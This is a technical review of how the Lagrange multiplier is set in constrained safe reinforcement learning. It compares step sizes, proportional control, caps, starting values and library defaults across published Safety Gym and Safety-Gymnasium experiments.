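Stooke and colleagues compared step sizes of 0.001 and 0.1 in DoggoButton1 to find out why large steps lower the return. They plotted the share of weight on cost, u = λ/(1 + λ). At a step size of 0.1, u jumped between 0 and nearly 1 throughout the first 500 or so updates. The cost responded quickly and stopped oscillating, but the long-term return was lower.

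A large step size can cause such jumps in a single update. Suppose the cost is 100 above the limit of 200 and the program uses raw costs. At a step size of 0.1, one update adds 10 to the multiplier, which moves u from 0 to 0.91. At 0.001, the same update adds 0.1 and moves u to 0.09. A batch of 13,312 steps amounts to only about 13 full episodes, so the measured cost is noisy, and a multiplier with a large step size passes much of that noise on to the policy.

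A third set of runs kept the step size at 0.001 and added a term proportional to the current excess cost. The multiplier was fairly steady, most of the cost oscillation disappeared and the return stayed high. Since these agents faced the same limit as those with the fast multiplier, the constraint alone cannot explain why the latter lost return. Stooke and colleagues suggest that a steady multiplier lets the agent learn about reward in every round, while large fluctuations interrupt that learning. This is plausible, but the runs also differ in how closely the cost followed the limit, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the fluctuations.

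### Adding a proportional term

The basic update stores past violations in the multiplier. The proportional version stores them in a separate running total, I, and adds a response to the current excess e:

new I = max(0, old I + e)

λ = max(0, K_P e + K_I I)

K_I acts as the multiplier step size, and K_P scales the proportional term. With K_P = 0, the formula reduces to the basic update.

Suppose K_I is 0.001, K_P is 0.02 and the cost stays 35 above the limit for 20 epochs. The running total reaches 700, so the integral and proportional terms each contribute 0.7 and the multiplier is 1.4. If the cost then drops to 5 below the limit, the multiplier falls to about 0.6 in a single update. Under the basic update, it would fall only from 0.7 to 0.695. The proportional term raises the multiplier during a violation and removes that increase when the violation ends. In the oscillator, a proportional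 strength of 1 doubles the friction and raises the multiplier rate at which oscillation begins from 1/4 to 1.

The proportional term considerably widened the range of workable step sizes. Stooke and colleagues tested proportional strengths of 0.25 and 1. In DoggoGoal2, both reduced most of the cost oscillation to the level of the noise at step sizes above 0.0001, and the return stayed relatively high at step sizes below 0.1. In all four tasks, the term lowered cumulative violation at step sizes below 0.1, but at larger step sizes the accumulating term dominated. In DoggoButton1, single runs with cost limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200 all oscillated at a step size of 0.01, and a proportional strength of 1 damped the oscillations at every limit.

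The proportional term can reduce violation only so far when the step size is small. Once the cost settles at the limit, e is zero and so is the proportional term. The running total must then supply the whole balancing value, so it has to reach λ*/K_I, and only cost above the limit can raise it. With a balancing value of 1, a step size of 0.001 and a total that starts at zero, the cumulative violation is at least 1,000 with or without the proportional term. Damping removes only the additional violation caused by repeated swings.

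Later benchmark results for such controllers are mixed. In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared PPO-Lagrangian with a version that has a proportional term and a derivative term, which responds to increases in cost. They used the same controller settings in every task. During training, the controller earned similar rewards to PPO-Lagrangian and spent less time far above the cost limit. However, its final policies exceeded the limit in 11 of the 20 easier navigation tasks, compared with 6 for PPO-Lagrangian. In CarGoal1, the controller's final policy earned 3 percent of unconstrained PPO's return with a cost 2.5 times the limit, while PPO-Lagrangian's earned 43 percent with a cost 0.4 times the limit.

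The controller, which has proportional and derivative terms, did better than PPO-Lagrangian on HASARD, a benchmark in which the agent sees the world through first-person images. Yu and colleagues tabulate archived results for six tasks at three difficulty levels, mostly with three runs per setting. The controller had a higher average reward in all 18 settings. It met the cost limit in 9 of them, while PPO-Lagrangian met it in 3, although many of the violations were by only a few percent.

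Neither benchmark isolates the proportional term. In Ji and colleagues' comparison, for example, PPO-Lagrangian updates its multiplier with Adam at a learning rate of 0.035, while the controller uses an integral strength of 0.01. Stooke and colleagues varied one setting at a time but chose the controller's settings by hand. Their results show that a proportional term makes the step size easier to choose, but not that one set of controller settings will work in every task.

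### Whether large steps cause oscillation

Ji and colleagues warn that a high multiplier learning rate causes excessive oscillation and slows convergence, whereas Stooke and colleagues saw oscillation fade as the step size grew. Most of this apparent contradiction disappears when we distinguish oscillation of the cost from oscillation of the multiplier.

Stooke and colleagues found that as the step size grew, the cost became steadier and the multiplier more erratic. The oscillator behaves similarly at high multiplier rates.

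The warning from Ji and colleagues does not specify what oscillates, and they report no step-size sweep to support it. In the same list of advice, they say that the multiplier oscillates when the proportional strength is too high. Their experiments counted how often the cost during training was far above or far below the limit. PPO-Lagrangian spent more time at both extremes than CPO, which recalculates its penalty at every policy update. That comparison shows that cost can oscillate under PPO-Lagrangian, but it used only one learning rate, so it does not show the effect of raising that rate.

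Stooke and colleagues smoothed their cost curves for the fast multiplier, which could hide rapid swings between updates. But smoothing cannot explain the drop in cumulative violation, which adds up the cost above the limit from every round. Their result is therefore good evidence that larger steps reduced violations in these four tasks. It does not rule out growing cost swings in programs with a longer delay between a change in the policy and the multiplier's response.

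In experiments by Yu and colleagues, a more active multiplier again accompanied a steadier cost. They compared their search-based method, Structural Dual Adaptation (SDLA), with PPO-Lagrangian on two tasks in which simulated robots, Ant and Walker2d, earn reward for moving but must respect a speed limit. The cost limit was 25.

| Task and method | Average change in λ per update | Updates above the limit | Average excess, counting safe updates as 0 | Updates that crossed the limit |
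|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, PPO-Lagrangian | 0.0075 | 38.7% | 3.25 | 5.2% |
| Ant, SDLA | 0.0865 | 6.7% | 0.18 | 3.4% |
| Walker2d, PPO-Lagrangian | 0.0115 | 41.7% | 4.90 | 9.0% |
| Walker2d, SDLA | 0.1154 | 13.0% | 1.41 | 4.0% |

The multiplier moved at least ten times as far per update under SDLA as under PPO-Lagrangian, yet the cost crossed the limit less often. On Ant, Yu and colleagues report similar average returns, 3,200 for SDLA and 3,206 for PPO-Lagrangian, and final costs under the limit for both. But over 500 updates, the average excesses in the table add up to a cumulative violation of about 90 for SDLA and 1,630 for PPO-Lagrangian. The comparison cannot show how much of this gap a faster multiplier would close, because the methods differ in more than the multiplier's speed and no run gave PPO-Lagrangian a larger step size.

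### Off-policy training and state-dependent multipliers

Larger steps did more harm in methods that reuse old experience. PPO discards each batch after training on it, while off-policy methods store their experience and train repeatedly on random samples of it. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested the multiplier's learning rate in two off-policy methods.

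The two methods were an off-policy Lagrangian method with a single multiplier, tested on a car with a speed limit, and Feasible Actor-Critic, tested in a driving simulator. Feasible Actor-Critic uses a neural network to compute the multiplier from the agent's current state, as Bohez and colleagues did with the Minitaur. A car close to another vehicle can then face a heavier penalty than one on an empty road. The network ends in a softplus function.

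In both methods, the multiplier oscillated and made the learning curves uneven, and raising its learning rate could sharply reduce performance. The effect was especially strong in Feasible Actor-Critic, probably because all states share one network, so an update for a dangerous state also changes the multiplier in safe ones. Zhang and colleagues report learning curves but no measure of cumulative violation, so the size of the effect is hard to compare with the Safety Gym sweep.

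They recommend a multiplier learning rate far below the policy's, and their own defaults are 0.00001 and 0.0003. The ratio alone is a weak guide, because the multiplier's step also depends on the units of cost. The advice also comes from a setting with an unusually strict limit. The update there is:

new λ = max(0, old λ + η (Q_c − 0.1))

Q_c is a critic's prediction of future cost, averaged over stored experience. Each unsafe step has a cost of 1, discounted by 1 percent for each step into the future. An accurate prediction therefore lies between 0 and 100, so the excess can reach 99.9 but cannot fall below −0.1.

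As a result, the multiplier can rise up to 999 times as fast as it can fall. In PointGoal1 with a limit of 25, the ratio is only 39. At the default learning rate, lowering the multiplier by 1 takes at least a million updates if the critic is accurate, so an overshoot can suppress learning for the rest of training. A larger step size speeds up both the rise and the fall, so the imbalance remains.

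Delay may also contribute, because it can make a fast multiplier's swings grow. Unlike the episode costs that drive the multiplier in PPO-Lagrangian, the critic learns from stored experience and takes time to reflect a change in the policy. Zhang and colleagues tested neither explanation, but either could explain why larger steps were harmful here and reduced violations in Safety Gym.

At the default settings, the state-dependent multiplier often made the final policy safer. Zhang and colleagues compared Feasible Actor-Critic, which uses a state-dependent multiplier, with a single-multiplier method on six tasks, with five runs each. Feasible Actor-Critic had a lower average rate of unsafe steps in five tasks, but also a lower average return in four. The largest difference came in a task where a four-legged robot had to stay within a speed limit. The robot was unsafe in 27 percent of steps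 with the single multiplier and in 1 percent with the state-dependent multiplier. The single-multiplier runs varied widely, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 14 percentage points on either side of the average.

### Caps on the multiplier

A cap limits how far a fast multiplier can overshoot. Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, tested a range of caps in their FOCOPS method. Their notation is easy to misread: they write ν for the multiplier on cost and use λ for a temperature, which controls how strongly the policy responds to the advantages. With T for the temperature, and A_r and A_c for the reward and cost advantages, each update aims for:

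new probability ∝ old probability × exp((A_r − ν A_c)/T)

For an action with a reward advantage of 3 and a cost advantage of 1, the exponential factor is 3.8 at ν = 1 and T = 1.5. Raising ν to 2 lowers the factor to 1.9. The program then scales the new probabilities to sum to 1. The multiplier follows the basic update, except that the program keeps it between 0 and the cap.

Zhang, Vuong and Ross tried capping the multiplier at 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10, and leaving it uncapped, on six tasks in which simulated robots had to respect a speed limit. They set each limit to half the speed of an agent trained without constraints. A cap of 2 worked best, but removing the cap reduced performance by only 0.3 percent on average. Performance was more sensitive to the temperature. A temperature of 1.5 worked best, and the other values reduced performance by 7.4 percent on average.

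A cap has little effect if the multiplier rarely reaches it, and this may be common in speed-limit tasks. Yu and colleagues capped their multiplier at 10 and recorded how often it exceeded 9.5. It never exceeded 9.5 in four of five speed-limit tasks, and did so in 2.4 percent of updates in the fifth. The FOCOPS result therefore gives little information about the effect of a cap that the multiplier often reaches.

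Results on speed-limit tasks also generally depend less on the choice of algorithm. Ji and colleagues found that algorithms earned similar returns on these tasks, but oscillated markedly and differed more on navigation tasks, which have random layouts. A setting that hardly matters for a robot running in a straight line may therefore matter much more for one navigating around hazards.

### Replacing the step with a search

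SDLA's search covers multipliers from 0 to 10 and uses only the latest batch of episodes. When the answer lies strictly inside that range, it satisfies:

λ = β (c + m − d)

Here c is the average cost, d is the limit, and m is a second average that gives more weight to episodes with a high return after the penalty. The number β controls how strongly the multiplier responds. (It is unrelated to the gradient-ratio factor β.)

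If every episode has the same cost, m equals c and the formula becomes λ = β(2c − d). With the default β of 0.1 and a limit of 25, the multiplier is 0 up to a cost of 12.5, 1.5 at a cost of 20, and 3.5 at a cost of 30. SDLA therefore starts to penalize cost once it exceeds half the limit.

A drawback of SDLA's formula is that it contains no running total of past violations. In the basic update, the multiplier keeps moving until the cost is at the limit. In SDLA, each cost value corresponds to a fixed multiplier, so the final cost depends on how large a penalty the task needs. In the example with identical episodes, a task with a balancing value of 1 would settle near a cost of 17.5, below the limit, whereas a task with a balancing value of 5 would settle near 37.5, above it. Yu and colleagues prove that SDLA can reach the optimum exactly if β matches the balancing value, but that value is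 unknown before training.

They did not vary a multiplier step size, but their test of β is similar, because a larger β makes the multiplier react more strongly. The table gives their averages for the Ant speed-limit task with a cost limit of 25. An infinite β removes the quadratic penalty that restrains the multiplier.

| β | Return | Final cost | Average change in λ per update |
|---|---|---|---|
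| 0.1 | 3,200 | 19.7 | 0.087 |
| 0.5 | 3,132 | 12.4 | 0.359 |
| 1 | 3,089 | 15.3 | 0.497 |
| 2 | 3,095 | 10.5 | 0.559 |
| 5 | 3,108 | 11.7 | 0.764 |
| Infinite | 3,086 | 12.3 | 0.804 |

From the smallest β to the largest, the multiplier's movement increased ninefold and the return fell by 3.6 percent. An overactive multiplier also lowered the return in the Safety Gym sweep, but the loss here is small and close to the variation between runs. Every setting stayed below the limit. This was again a speed-limit task, so the same sweep in a navigation task might show a larger effect.

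Another experiment shows that the signal driving the multiplier can matter more than how far the multiplier moves. Yu and colleagues replaced the average cost c in the formula with a fixed value and adjusted β so that both versions would react identically if all episodes had the same cost. On Ant, the multiplier moved about as far per update with the fixed value (0.085) as with the current average (0.087), but the cost exceeded the limit in 24.8 percent of updates with the fixed value and 6.7 percent with the current average. On Swimmer, another speed-limit task, the cost exceeded the limit in 74.1 and 27.1 percent of updates, respectively.

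### Advice and evidence on the starting value

Ji and colleagues advise that a high starting value makes exploration safer but may prevent the agent from completing the task, while a low one delays the search for safe policies. This agrees with the mathematics, but they report no comparison of starting values to support it. Zhang and colleagues write that performance may depend heavily on the starting value and the learning rate, but their sensitivity tests of the multiplier vary only the learning rate. They started their single multiplier at 0, as did Stooke and colleagues. SDLA also starts at 0, but none of its searches uses the previous multiplier, so the starting value affects only the first policy update.

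The sweeps therefore do not measure the effect of λ0. By the accounting bound, starting at the balancing value prevents the most violation when the multiplier is slow. The same holds with a proportional term if the running total starts at λ*/K_I. An experiment that varied λ0 only with a fast multiplier could find almost no effect and miss a large one at slower settings. A useful test would combine several starting values with several step sizes and report the cost early in training separately from the final return.

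The possible delay is easier to estimate for Ji and colleagues' settings. Their multiplier takes about 29 Adam updates to rise from 0.001 to 1. Each update follows a batch of 20,000 steps, so the rise takes about 580,000 steps, or 580 episodes of 1,000 steps. That is short for training in simulation but long for a robot that can damage itself or its surroundings.

A low starting value does not guarantee that the agent will learn the task. In DoggoGoal2, Ji and colleagues started the multiplier at 0.001, but PPO-Lagrangian reached a return of only 0.06, compared with 42 for unconstrained PPO. The PPO-Lagrangian policy incurred no cost, which suggests that the robot barely moved. The multiplier may have grown large before the robot learned to walk. If so, a slower multiplier would help more than a lower starting value. But CPO, which carries no multiplier over from one update to the next, did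 no better, with a return of 0.03. The failure may therefore be due more to the difficulty of learning to walk under a constraint than to the starting value.

One experiment by Stooke and colleagues comes close to testing a high starting value for the multiplier, although they designed it for a different purpose. They trained the Point robot in PointGoal1 with a cost limit of 10, then raised the limit to 35 after 5 million steps, so training continued from a cautious policy and a multiplier suited to the stricter limit. They did the same in CarButton1, raising the limit from 50 to 100.

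Without a derivative term, the cost rose past the new limit, as it does in the oscillator when the policy starts well within the limit. Adding a derivative term made the cost rise more gradually and reduced the overshoot. So a high starting value can delay violations without preventing them. The experiment cannot show whether a high starting value would also prevent learning, because these robots had already learned their tasks when the limit changed.

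## Comparisons with the best fixed multiplier

Step-size sweeps compare learned multipliers only with one another. Researchers can measure the effect of adaptation itself by comparing a learned multiplier with the best fixed one. They train many policies, each with a different fixed multiplier, and plot the final cost against the multiplier. The multiplier at which the curve crosses the cost limit is an estimate of the balancing value λ*. If a policy trained with a learned multiplier ends at the same cost as one trained at λ* but with a lower return, the lower return comes from changing the multiplier during training. A higher return would mean that the agent benefits from a penalty that changes as it learns.

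Comparing multipliers by return works only if the policies' costs are nearly equal. A policy that exceeds the cost limit usually gets a higher return, so its return alone doesn't show that its multiplier was better.

### Eight tasks and 2,480 runs

Spoor and colleagues made this comparison in a paper from October 2025, which they revised with new experiments in March 2026. The revised version covers eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. In four, the Point robot circles, reaches goals, presses buttons or pushes a box. In the other four, the simulated robots Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant must run as fast as possible within a speed limit.

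For each task, Spoor and colleagues trained policies at 25 fixed multipliers from 0.1 to 10, each about 21 percent larger than the one before, with ten random seeds per value. This took 2,000 runs in total. Another 480 runs compared three methods at two cost limits per task: a multiplier fixed at the estimated λ*, a gradient update, and a controller with proportional and integral terms. Each run lasted 35 million steps, or 1,750 epochs, and took about 23 hours on one processor core. Estimating λ* for a single task took 250 runs, so the fixed multiplier serves as a benchmark and doesn't save computation compared with learning the multiplier.

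The learned multipliers started at 1. The gradient update had a step size of 0.035, both of the controller's strengths were 0.0001, and every run used the gradient-ratio factor. The table gives average return and average cost over the last 5 percent of training for seven of the 16 combinations of task and limit.

| Task | Cost limit | Fixed at λ* | Gradient update | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
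| PointGoal1 | 10 | 5.8 / 8.5 | 6.6 / 9.1 | 22.3 / 27.5 |
| PointGoal1 | 25 | 23.8 / 25.5 | 22.8 / 25.5 | 24.7 / 30.8 |
| PointCircle1 | 25 | 45.2 / 4.8 | 41.8 / 19.9 | 46.1 / 23.4 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 2,862 / 4.8 | 2,746 / 22.3 | 2,965 / 16.8 |
| HalfCheetah | 400 | 4,089 / 284 | 2,940 / 315 | 3,366 / 387 |
| Ant | 25 | −2,602 / 0.5 | 3,387 / 27.8 | 3,332 / 18.6 |
| Ant | 400 | 4,023 / 506 | 2,727 / 323 | 2,204 / 377 |

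PointGoal1 gives the clearest comparison because the fixed multiplier and the gradient update ended at nearly the same cost. The gradient update's return was 4 percent lower at a limit of 25 and 14 percent higher at a limit of 10, but the runs varied enough that chance could explain either difference. Adapting the multiplier therefore reduced return little or not at all on this task. The controller's high return at a limit of 10 doesn't count in its favor, because its cost was almost three times the limit. The fixed multiplier chosen for a limit of 25 had a higher return than that and a slightly lower cost.

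Adaptation appears to reduce return more in the speed-limit tasks when the limit is loose. At a limit of 400, the fixed multiplier's return was 18 to 48 percent higher than the gradient update's on all four robots. The fixed multiplier exceeded the limit on three of them, but on HalfCheetah it had both the higher return and the lower cost. The gradient update's results also look wrong. Any policy with a cost below 25 also satisfies a limit of 400, so loosening the limit should never reduce the best return. Yet on Ant the gradient update's return fell from 3,387 to 2,727, and on Hopper it stayed at 1,683 while the cost rose from 25 to 358. On both robots, cost increased without any gain in return. The averages are uncertain, with standard deviations of up to 1,972 for the fixed multiplier, but its average return was higher on every robot.

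### Why no method wins throughout

Among methods whose average cost met the limit, the gradient update had the highest return in seven of the 16 settings, the controller in six and the fixed multiplier in two. In the remaining setting, PointGoal1 at a limit of 25, all three exceeded the limit. Spoor and colleagues conclude that the best method depends on the task and on how restrictive the limit is. They measure restrictiveness by the slope of the return-cost curve. On Hopper, for instance, the curve is steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again.

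In theory, the curve of best return against permitted cost is concave, so it can't become steeper again as the limit loosens. The Hopper curve does, so it must partly reflect how well PPO trained each policy or how the results were smoothed, not just the trade-off between speed and safety.

The scoring rule also affects the ranking. On the button task with a cost limit of 25, the gradient update had a return of 5.59 at a cost of 26.7, and the controller had a return of 5.41 at a cost of 24.9. The controller ranks higher because the gradient update's average cost was 7 percent over the limit. However, the controller's costs had a standard deviation of 8.4, so some of its runs probably exceeded the limit too.

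Much of the controller's uneven record probably comes from its settings. With a proportional strength of 0.0001, an excess of 25 adds only 0.0025 to the multiplier, so the controller is almost the same as the basic update with a step size of 0.0001. Stooke and colleagues damped oscillation with a proportional term at least 250 times as strong, after allowing for the scaling of costs. A multiplier that changes this slowly can fail to bring costs down to a strict limit before training ends. On PointGoal1 with a limit of 10, the controller finished 17.5 above the limit, and an excess of that size in all 1,750 epochs would have raised the multiplier by only about 3. Spoor and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a single configuration, so their results are weak evidence against proportional control in general.

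The gradient update matched the cost limit most closely. Across the 16 settings, its average cost differed from the limit by a mean of 10 percent, compared with 28 percent for the controller and 41 percent for the fixed multiplier.

### Why a fixed multiplier misses the limit

The fixed multiplier did worst on this measure even though Spoor and colleagues chose it to meet the limit. They read λ* off a curve that they had averaged over seeds and smoothed. If the cost is 45 at λ = 1 and 5 at λ = 1.2, the smoothed curve crosses 25 at about 1.1, but a policy trained with that multiplier may end with a cost near 45 or near 5.

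The speed-limit results fit this explanation. At a limit of 25, the fixed multiplier's cost was between 0.5 and 6.3 on all four robots, leaving about three quarters or more of the allowance unused. On Walker2d at a limit of 400, the average cost was 410, close to the target, but the standard deviation was 319. On HalfCheetah at the same limit, the average was 284 and the standard deviation 428. Cost cannot be negative, so at least one of those ten runs had a cost of about 700 or more. Someone who trained a single policy with the "correct" multiplier could easily get a very unsafe policy.

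The gradient-ratio factor may make the problem worse, because with it no fixed multiplier brings the oscillator's cost to the limit. Noise in real gradients weakens this effect, and λ* in the experiments still varied with task and limit instead of always being 1. But one would expect the factor to produce a steep cost curve, so the comparison may disadvantage fixed multipliers more than a comparison using ordinary fixed penalties would.

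A learned multiplier can correct such errors because it responds to the cost of its own run. If one seed produces a high-cost policy and another a low-cost one, the two runs end up with different multipliers. The fixed multiplier has no such feedback. On Ant at a limit of 25, its average return was −2,602 with a standard deviation of 6,697, so at least one run failed badly, and the method had no way to lower the penalty. Returns can still vary widely with feedback; the controller's had a standard deviation of 4,392 on Ant at a limit of 400.

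### The optimizer behind the gradient update

Spoor and colleagues call their standard method gradient ascent and give the basic update with its projection at zero. They list the multiplier's step size but not its optimizer. They ran the experiments with OmniSafe, whose source code lets the user choose the optimizer, so the formula in the paper could describe either plain gradient steps or Adam. Indirect evidence makes Adam more likely. The first version of the paper used a starting value of 0.001 and a step size of 0.035, the same pair that SafePO documents for Adam.

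The choice between a plain update and Adam determines whether the starting value of 1 had any effect. In each epoch, OmniSafe updates the multiplier before it trains the policy. At the start of a speed-limit task, a robot that cannot yet run incurs almost no cost. With a limit of 400, a plain update would subtract 14 from the multiplier and the projection would set it to zero, so the policy would never train with a multiplier of 1. Adam would subtract 0.035 per epoch, so the multiplier would take 29 epochs to reach zero.

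Whether the gradient method uses plain updates or Adam also changes what the table compares. With plain updates, its multiplier moves 350 times as fast as the controller's at any excess. With Adam and a steady excess, it moves 20 times as fast when the excess is 17.5 and at the same speed when the excess is 350. With Adam, the two methods therefore differ most near the limit, where the controller's multiplier hardly moves but Adam's steps stay roughly the same size.

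### The first version and the revision

The first version, *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, makes a stronger claim for learned multipliers. It covers only the four navigation tasks and compares the methods at a limit of 25. The gradient update matched the best fixed multiplier on the circle and goal tasks and outperformed it on the button and push tasks. Spoor and colleagues attributed the gains to training proceeding very differently when the multiplier changes.

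The revised experiments do not clearly repeat those gains. On the push task, the gradient update had a lower return than the fixed multiplier (4.38 against 4.96), at a slightly lower cost. On the button task, its return was higher (5.59 against 3.79), but its cost was almost twice as high and over the limit. The revision concludes instead that no method performs best in all cases.

One possible reason is the starting value, which was 0.001 in the first version and 1 in the second. A multiplier that starts near zero lets the agent learn the task before the penalty grows, whereas a multiplier fixed at λ* penalizes cost from the first epoch. If the optimizer was Adam, the multiplier would take about 143 epochs, or 2.9 million steps, to rise from 0.001 to 5, a value within the range tested for PointGoal1. The agent would learn with almost no penalty during this phase, and starting at 1 shortens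 it. This explanation is consistent with Tessler and colleagues' argument that a large early penalty can trap the agent in a poor local optimum.

These comparisons offer no stronger evidence on the starting value than this, and it is weak. Between the two versions, Spoor and colleagues also enlarged the network layers from 64 to 512 units, raised the batch size from 64 to 1,024, and tested a different range of fixed multipliers. The first version doesn't list the gradient-ratio factor among its settings, so a multiplier of 1 may not mean the same thing in both. Any of these changes could have removed the advantage.

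The first version also reports that the controller's multiplier was much steadier than the gradient update's, though the cost was unstable near the limit with both methods. The controller's gains were already 0.0001 in those runs, so its slow integral term is enough to explain the steadier multiplier.

### The first 95 percent of training

The scores in the revised comparison cover only about the last 88 of 1,750 epochs, and each learning method used one starting value and one set of step sizes. The results therefore cannot show how either setting affects early violations. The fixed runs would be a useful baseline for measuring this effect, since a policy trained at λ* from the first epoch shows how much violation remains when the multiplier does not have to rise first.

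In the first version, Spoor and colleagues question whether violations during training should be the main concern. They argue that Lagrangian methods approach the limit only gradually, so it may make more sense to deploy the best policy found during training. This is reasonable for training in simulation, but not for a robot that learns among people. The revision raises the idea of training with a stricter limit than the real one, because a method that meets the limit on average can still break it in individual runs. It also recommends testing every method at several limits, for example 15 and 40 on PointGoal1.

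The results may not carry over to other training algorithms. In a preliminary test on the circle task with five seeds, Spoor and colleagues replaced PPO with the off-policy method SAC. The curve of return against cost changed shape, and PPO offered the better trade-off.

### Using a fixed sweep to set the cap and the step size

A sweep of fixed multipliers can also supply settings for a learned one. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) use a sweep this way in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, for a policy that has finished training. The policy is a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, and it learned to imitate a teacher's behaviour over many episodes. At test time it runs on an unfamiliar task for 10 to 50 episodes. Its weights stay fixed, so it adapts only through the record of what has happened so far.

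A second output of the network predicts the immediate cost of each action. The multiplier uses this prediction to make costly actions less likely:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(−λ × predicted cost)

The multiplier starts at 0 and changes after every episode. With B for the cost limit of the current test and B_max for the highest limit used in that environment, the update is:

new λ = λ + η (episode cost − B) / B_max, clipped between 0 and λ_max

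To set the cap λ_max, Kwon and colleagues tried eight fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 on the training tasks and chose the largest one before the final return fell below 75 percent of the return without a penalty. They set the step size η equal to the cap. In PointGoal, for example, the cap is 30 and B_max is 50, so an episode that exceeds its limit by 25 raises the multiplier by 15, half the cap. With a cap of 1, an excess of half B_max would also raise the multiplier by half the cap, or 0.5. Basing the step size on the sweep thus adjusts for the arbitrary units that make a step size hard to transfer between tasks.

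The multiplier has to move this fast because it gets so few updates. Kwon and colleagues chose the ratio of step size to cap once, in a grid world called DarkRoom, picking 1 from the values 1, 3 and 10. At a ratio of 10, an excess of a tenth of B_max would raise the multiplier from 0 to its cap. At a ratio of 1, the average multiplier on the training tasks peaked at 25 to 46 percent of the cap and then declined slowly.

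They also compared the adaptive multiplier with a fixed one from the same sweep, choosing the value with the fewest violations among those that did not clearly reduce the return. No value met this condition in CarGoal, so they used the one that came closest. The table shows averages over three seeds on unfamiliar tasks. The average violation is the positive part of the excess cost, averaged over all episodes, including the first.

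| Environment | Cap | Fixed λ | Return with λ = 0 / fixed / adaptive | Average violation with λ = 0 / fixed / adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom | 1 | 0.3 | 0.877 / 0.831 / 0.832 | 0.54 / 0.46 / 0.39 |
| PointGoal | 30 | 1 | 0.156 / 0.150 / 0.164 | 4.24 / 4.43 / 3.88 |
| CarGoal | 10 | 0.3 | 0.506 / 0.484 / 0.461 | 5.72 / 5.06 / 3.99 |
| HalfCheetah | 10 | 0.3 | 220.9 / 220.8 / 218.5 | 2.20 / 2.25 / 1.99 |
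| Ant | 30 | 10 | 289.0 / 274.4 / 286.4 | 1.56 / 1.78 / 2.23 |

The adaptive multiplier had the smallest average violation in every environment except Ant. In PointGoal, CarGoal and HalfCheetah, however, it peaked well above the fixed value, so the improvement could be due to a larger penalty rather than to feedback. Kwon and colleagues did not test a fixed multiplier equal to the adaptive multiplier's average. DarkRoom comes closest to a fair test, because the two penalties were similar there. Returns in DarkRoom were practically equal, and adaptation reduced the average violation by 15 percent.

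On Ant, violations were less frequent but larger with the adaptive multiplier than with no penalty, and the average violation rose by 43 percent. The network predicts only the cost of the next step, so a penalty can steer the robot away from a small immediate cost and into a larger one later. In the sweeps of fixed multipliers for PointGoal and CarGoal, a larger multiplier sometimes led to more frequent violations. The usual update relies on a larger multiplier reducing violations. Where it doesn't, a violation raises the multiplier, which can cause further violations.

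Every test starts at λ = 0, so the multiplier does nothing to prevent violations during the first episode, which is a tenth of the test in the speed-limit tasks. Violations fell after that episode in all five environments. Starting at the fixed value from the same sweep might have prevented some of the first-episode violations, but Kwon and colleagues tried no other starting value.

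## Multiplier settings in public code and language-model training

Sweeping the multiplier settings for every task takes a lot of compute, so researchers often use the settings from a public library. Several libraries implement PPO-Lagrangian, but their multipliers start at different values and change at very different speeds in response to the same constraint violation.

### Default settings in one unit

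Ray and colleagues released the code for their 2019 benchmark as Safety Starter Agents. Its PPO-Lagrangian implementation appears to start a softplus multiplier at 1 and update it with Adam. The table's entries for this code are less certain than the rest.

| Code | Starting value | Step size | Optimizer | Parameterization | Cap | Divides by 1 + λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Starter Agents | 1 | 0.05 | Adam | Softplus | None | Yes |
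| SafePO | 0.001 | 0.035 | Adam | Clipped | None listed | Yes |
| OmniSafe | User's choice | User's choice | User's choice | Clipped | Optional | Yes |
| FSRL | None listed | 0.0005, plus a proportional strength of 0.05 | None | Controller | None listed | By default |
| Stooke and colleagues | 0 | 0.0001 to 0.1 | None | Clipped | None listed | Yes |

OmniSafe sets the multiplier's starting value, step size and optimizer in a preset file, not in the multiplier class. The preset loads when the user runs PPO-Lagrangian by name, and the user can override any of the three settings. FSRL also has an agent named PPO-Lagrangian, but that agent computes its multiplier with a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller.

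To compare the speeds, suppose the cost stays 25 above the limit. The next table shows how many updates, usually one per epoch, the multiplier takes to reach 1 and to reach 5.

| Code | Updates to reach 1 | Updates to reach 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Starter Agents | 0 | 89 |
| SafePO | 29 | 143 |
| OmniSafe with SafePO's values and Adam | 29 | 143 |
| OmniSafe with SafePO's values and plain updates | 2 | 6 |
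| FSRL | 1 | 300 |
| Stooke and colleagues | 4 to 4,000 | 20 to 20,000 |

FSRL's multiplier reaches 1 sooner than SafePO's but takes longer to reach 5. If FSRL's controller combines the terms as Stooke and colleagues do, then when the cost is 25 above the limit, the proportional term immediately contributes 0.05 × 25 = 1.25, while the integral term adds only 0.0125 per update. Once the cost returns to the limit, only the integral term remains. Holding the multiplier at 1 then requires an accumulated excess of 2,000, which is 80 epochs at 25 above the limit.

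The range for Stooke and colleagues covers all the step sizes they tested. They divided the cost by ten, so if they also scaled the limit, an excess of 25 enters the update as 2.5. With raw costs, the ranges would be 1 to 400 and 2 to 2,000 updates.

The scaling also changes the penalty: when the cost is divided by ten, a multiplier of 1 penalizes each hazardous step by 0.1 instead of 1. FSRL standardizes the advantages, so its penalty per hazardous step varies from batch to batch. Equal values of λ are therefore not necessarily equally strict, and the counts compare only how fast the multipliers move.

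### Early training under the same name

If a robot drives through hazards from the start and incurs a cost of 50 under a limit of 25, Safety Starter Agents would give cost at least half of the total weight in the first policy update. SafePO would give it at most 3.5 percent, even if it updated the multiplier first. If the cost stayed at 50 until SafePO's multiplier reached 1, the accumulated violation would be 725. By then, under the same violation, the multiplier in Safety Starter Agents would have risen to about 2.1.

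The difference is smaller for a robot that hardly moves at first. Its cost is below the limit, so SafePO's multiplier goes to zero and the Safety Starter Agents multiplier starts to fall. But a softplus multiplier trained with Adam at a learning rate of 0.05 needs roughly 56 updates or more to fall from 1 to 0.1, so the robot would learn to move under a substantial penalty for many epochs. This penalty could prevent violations or stop the robot from learning the task.

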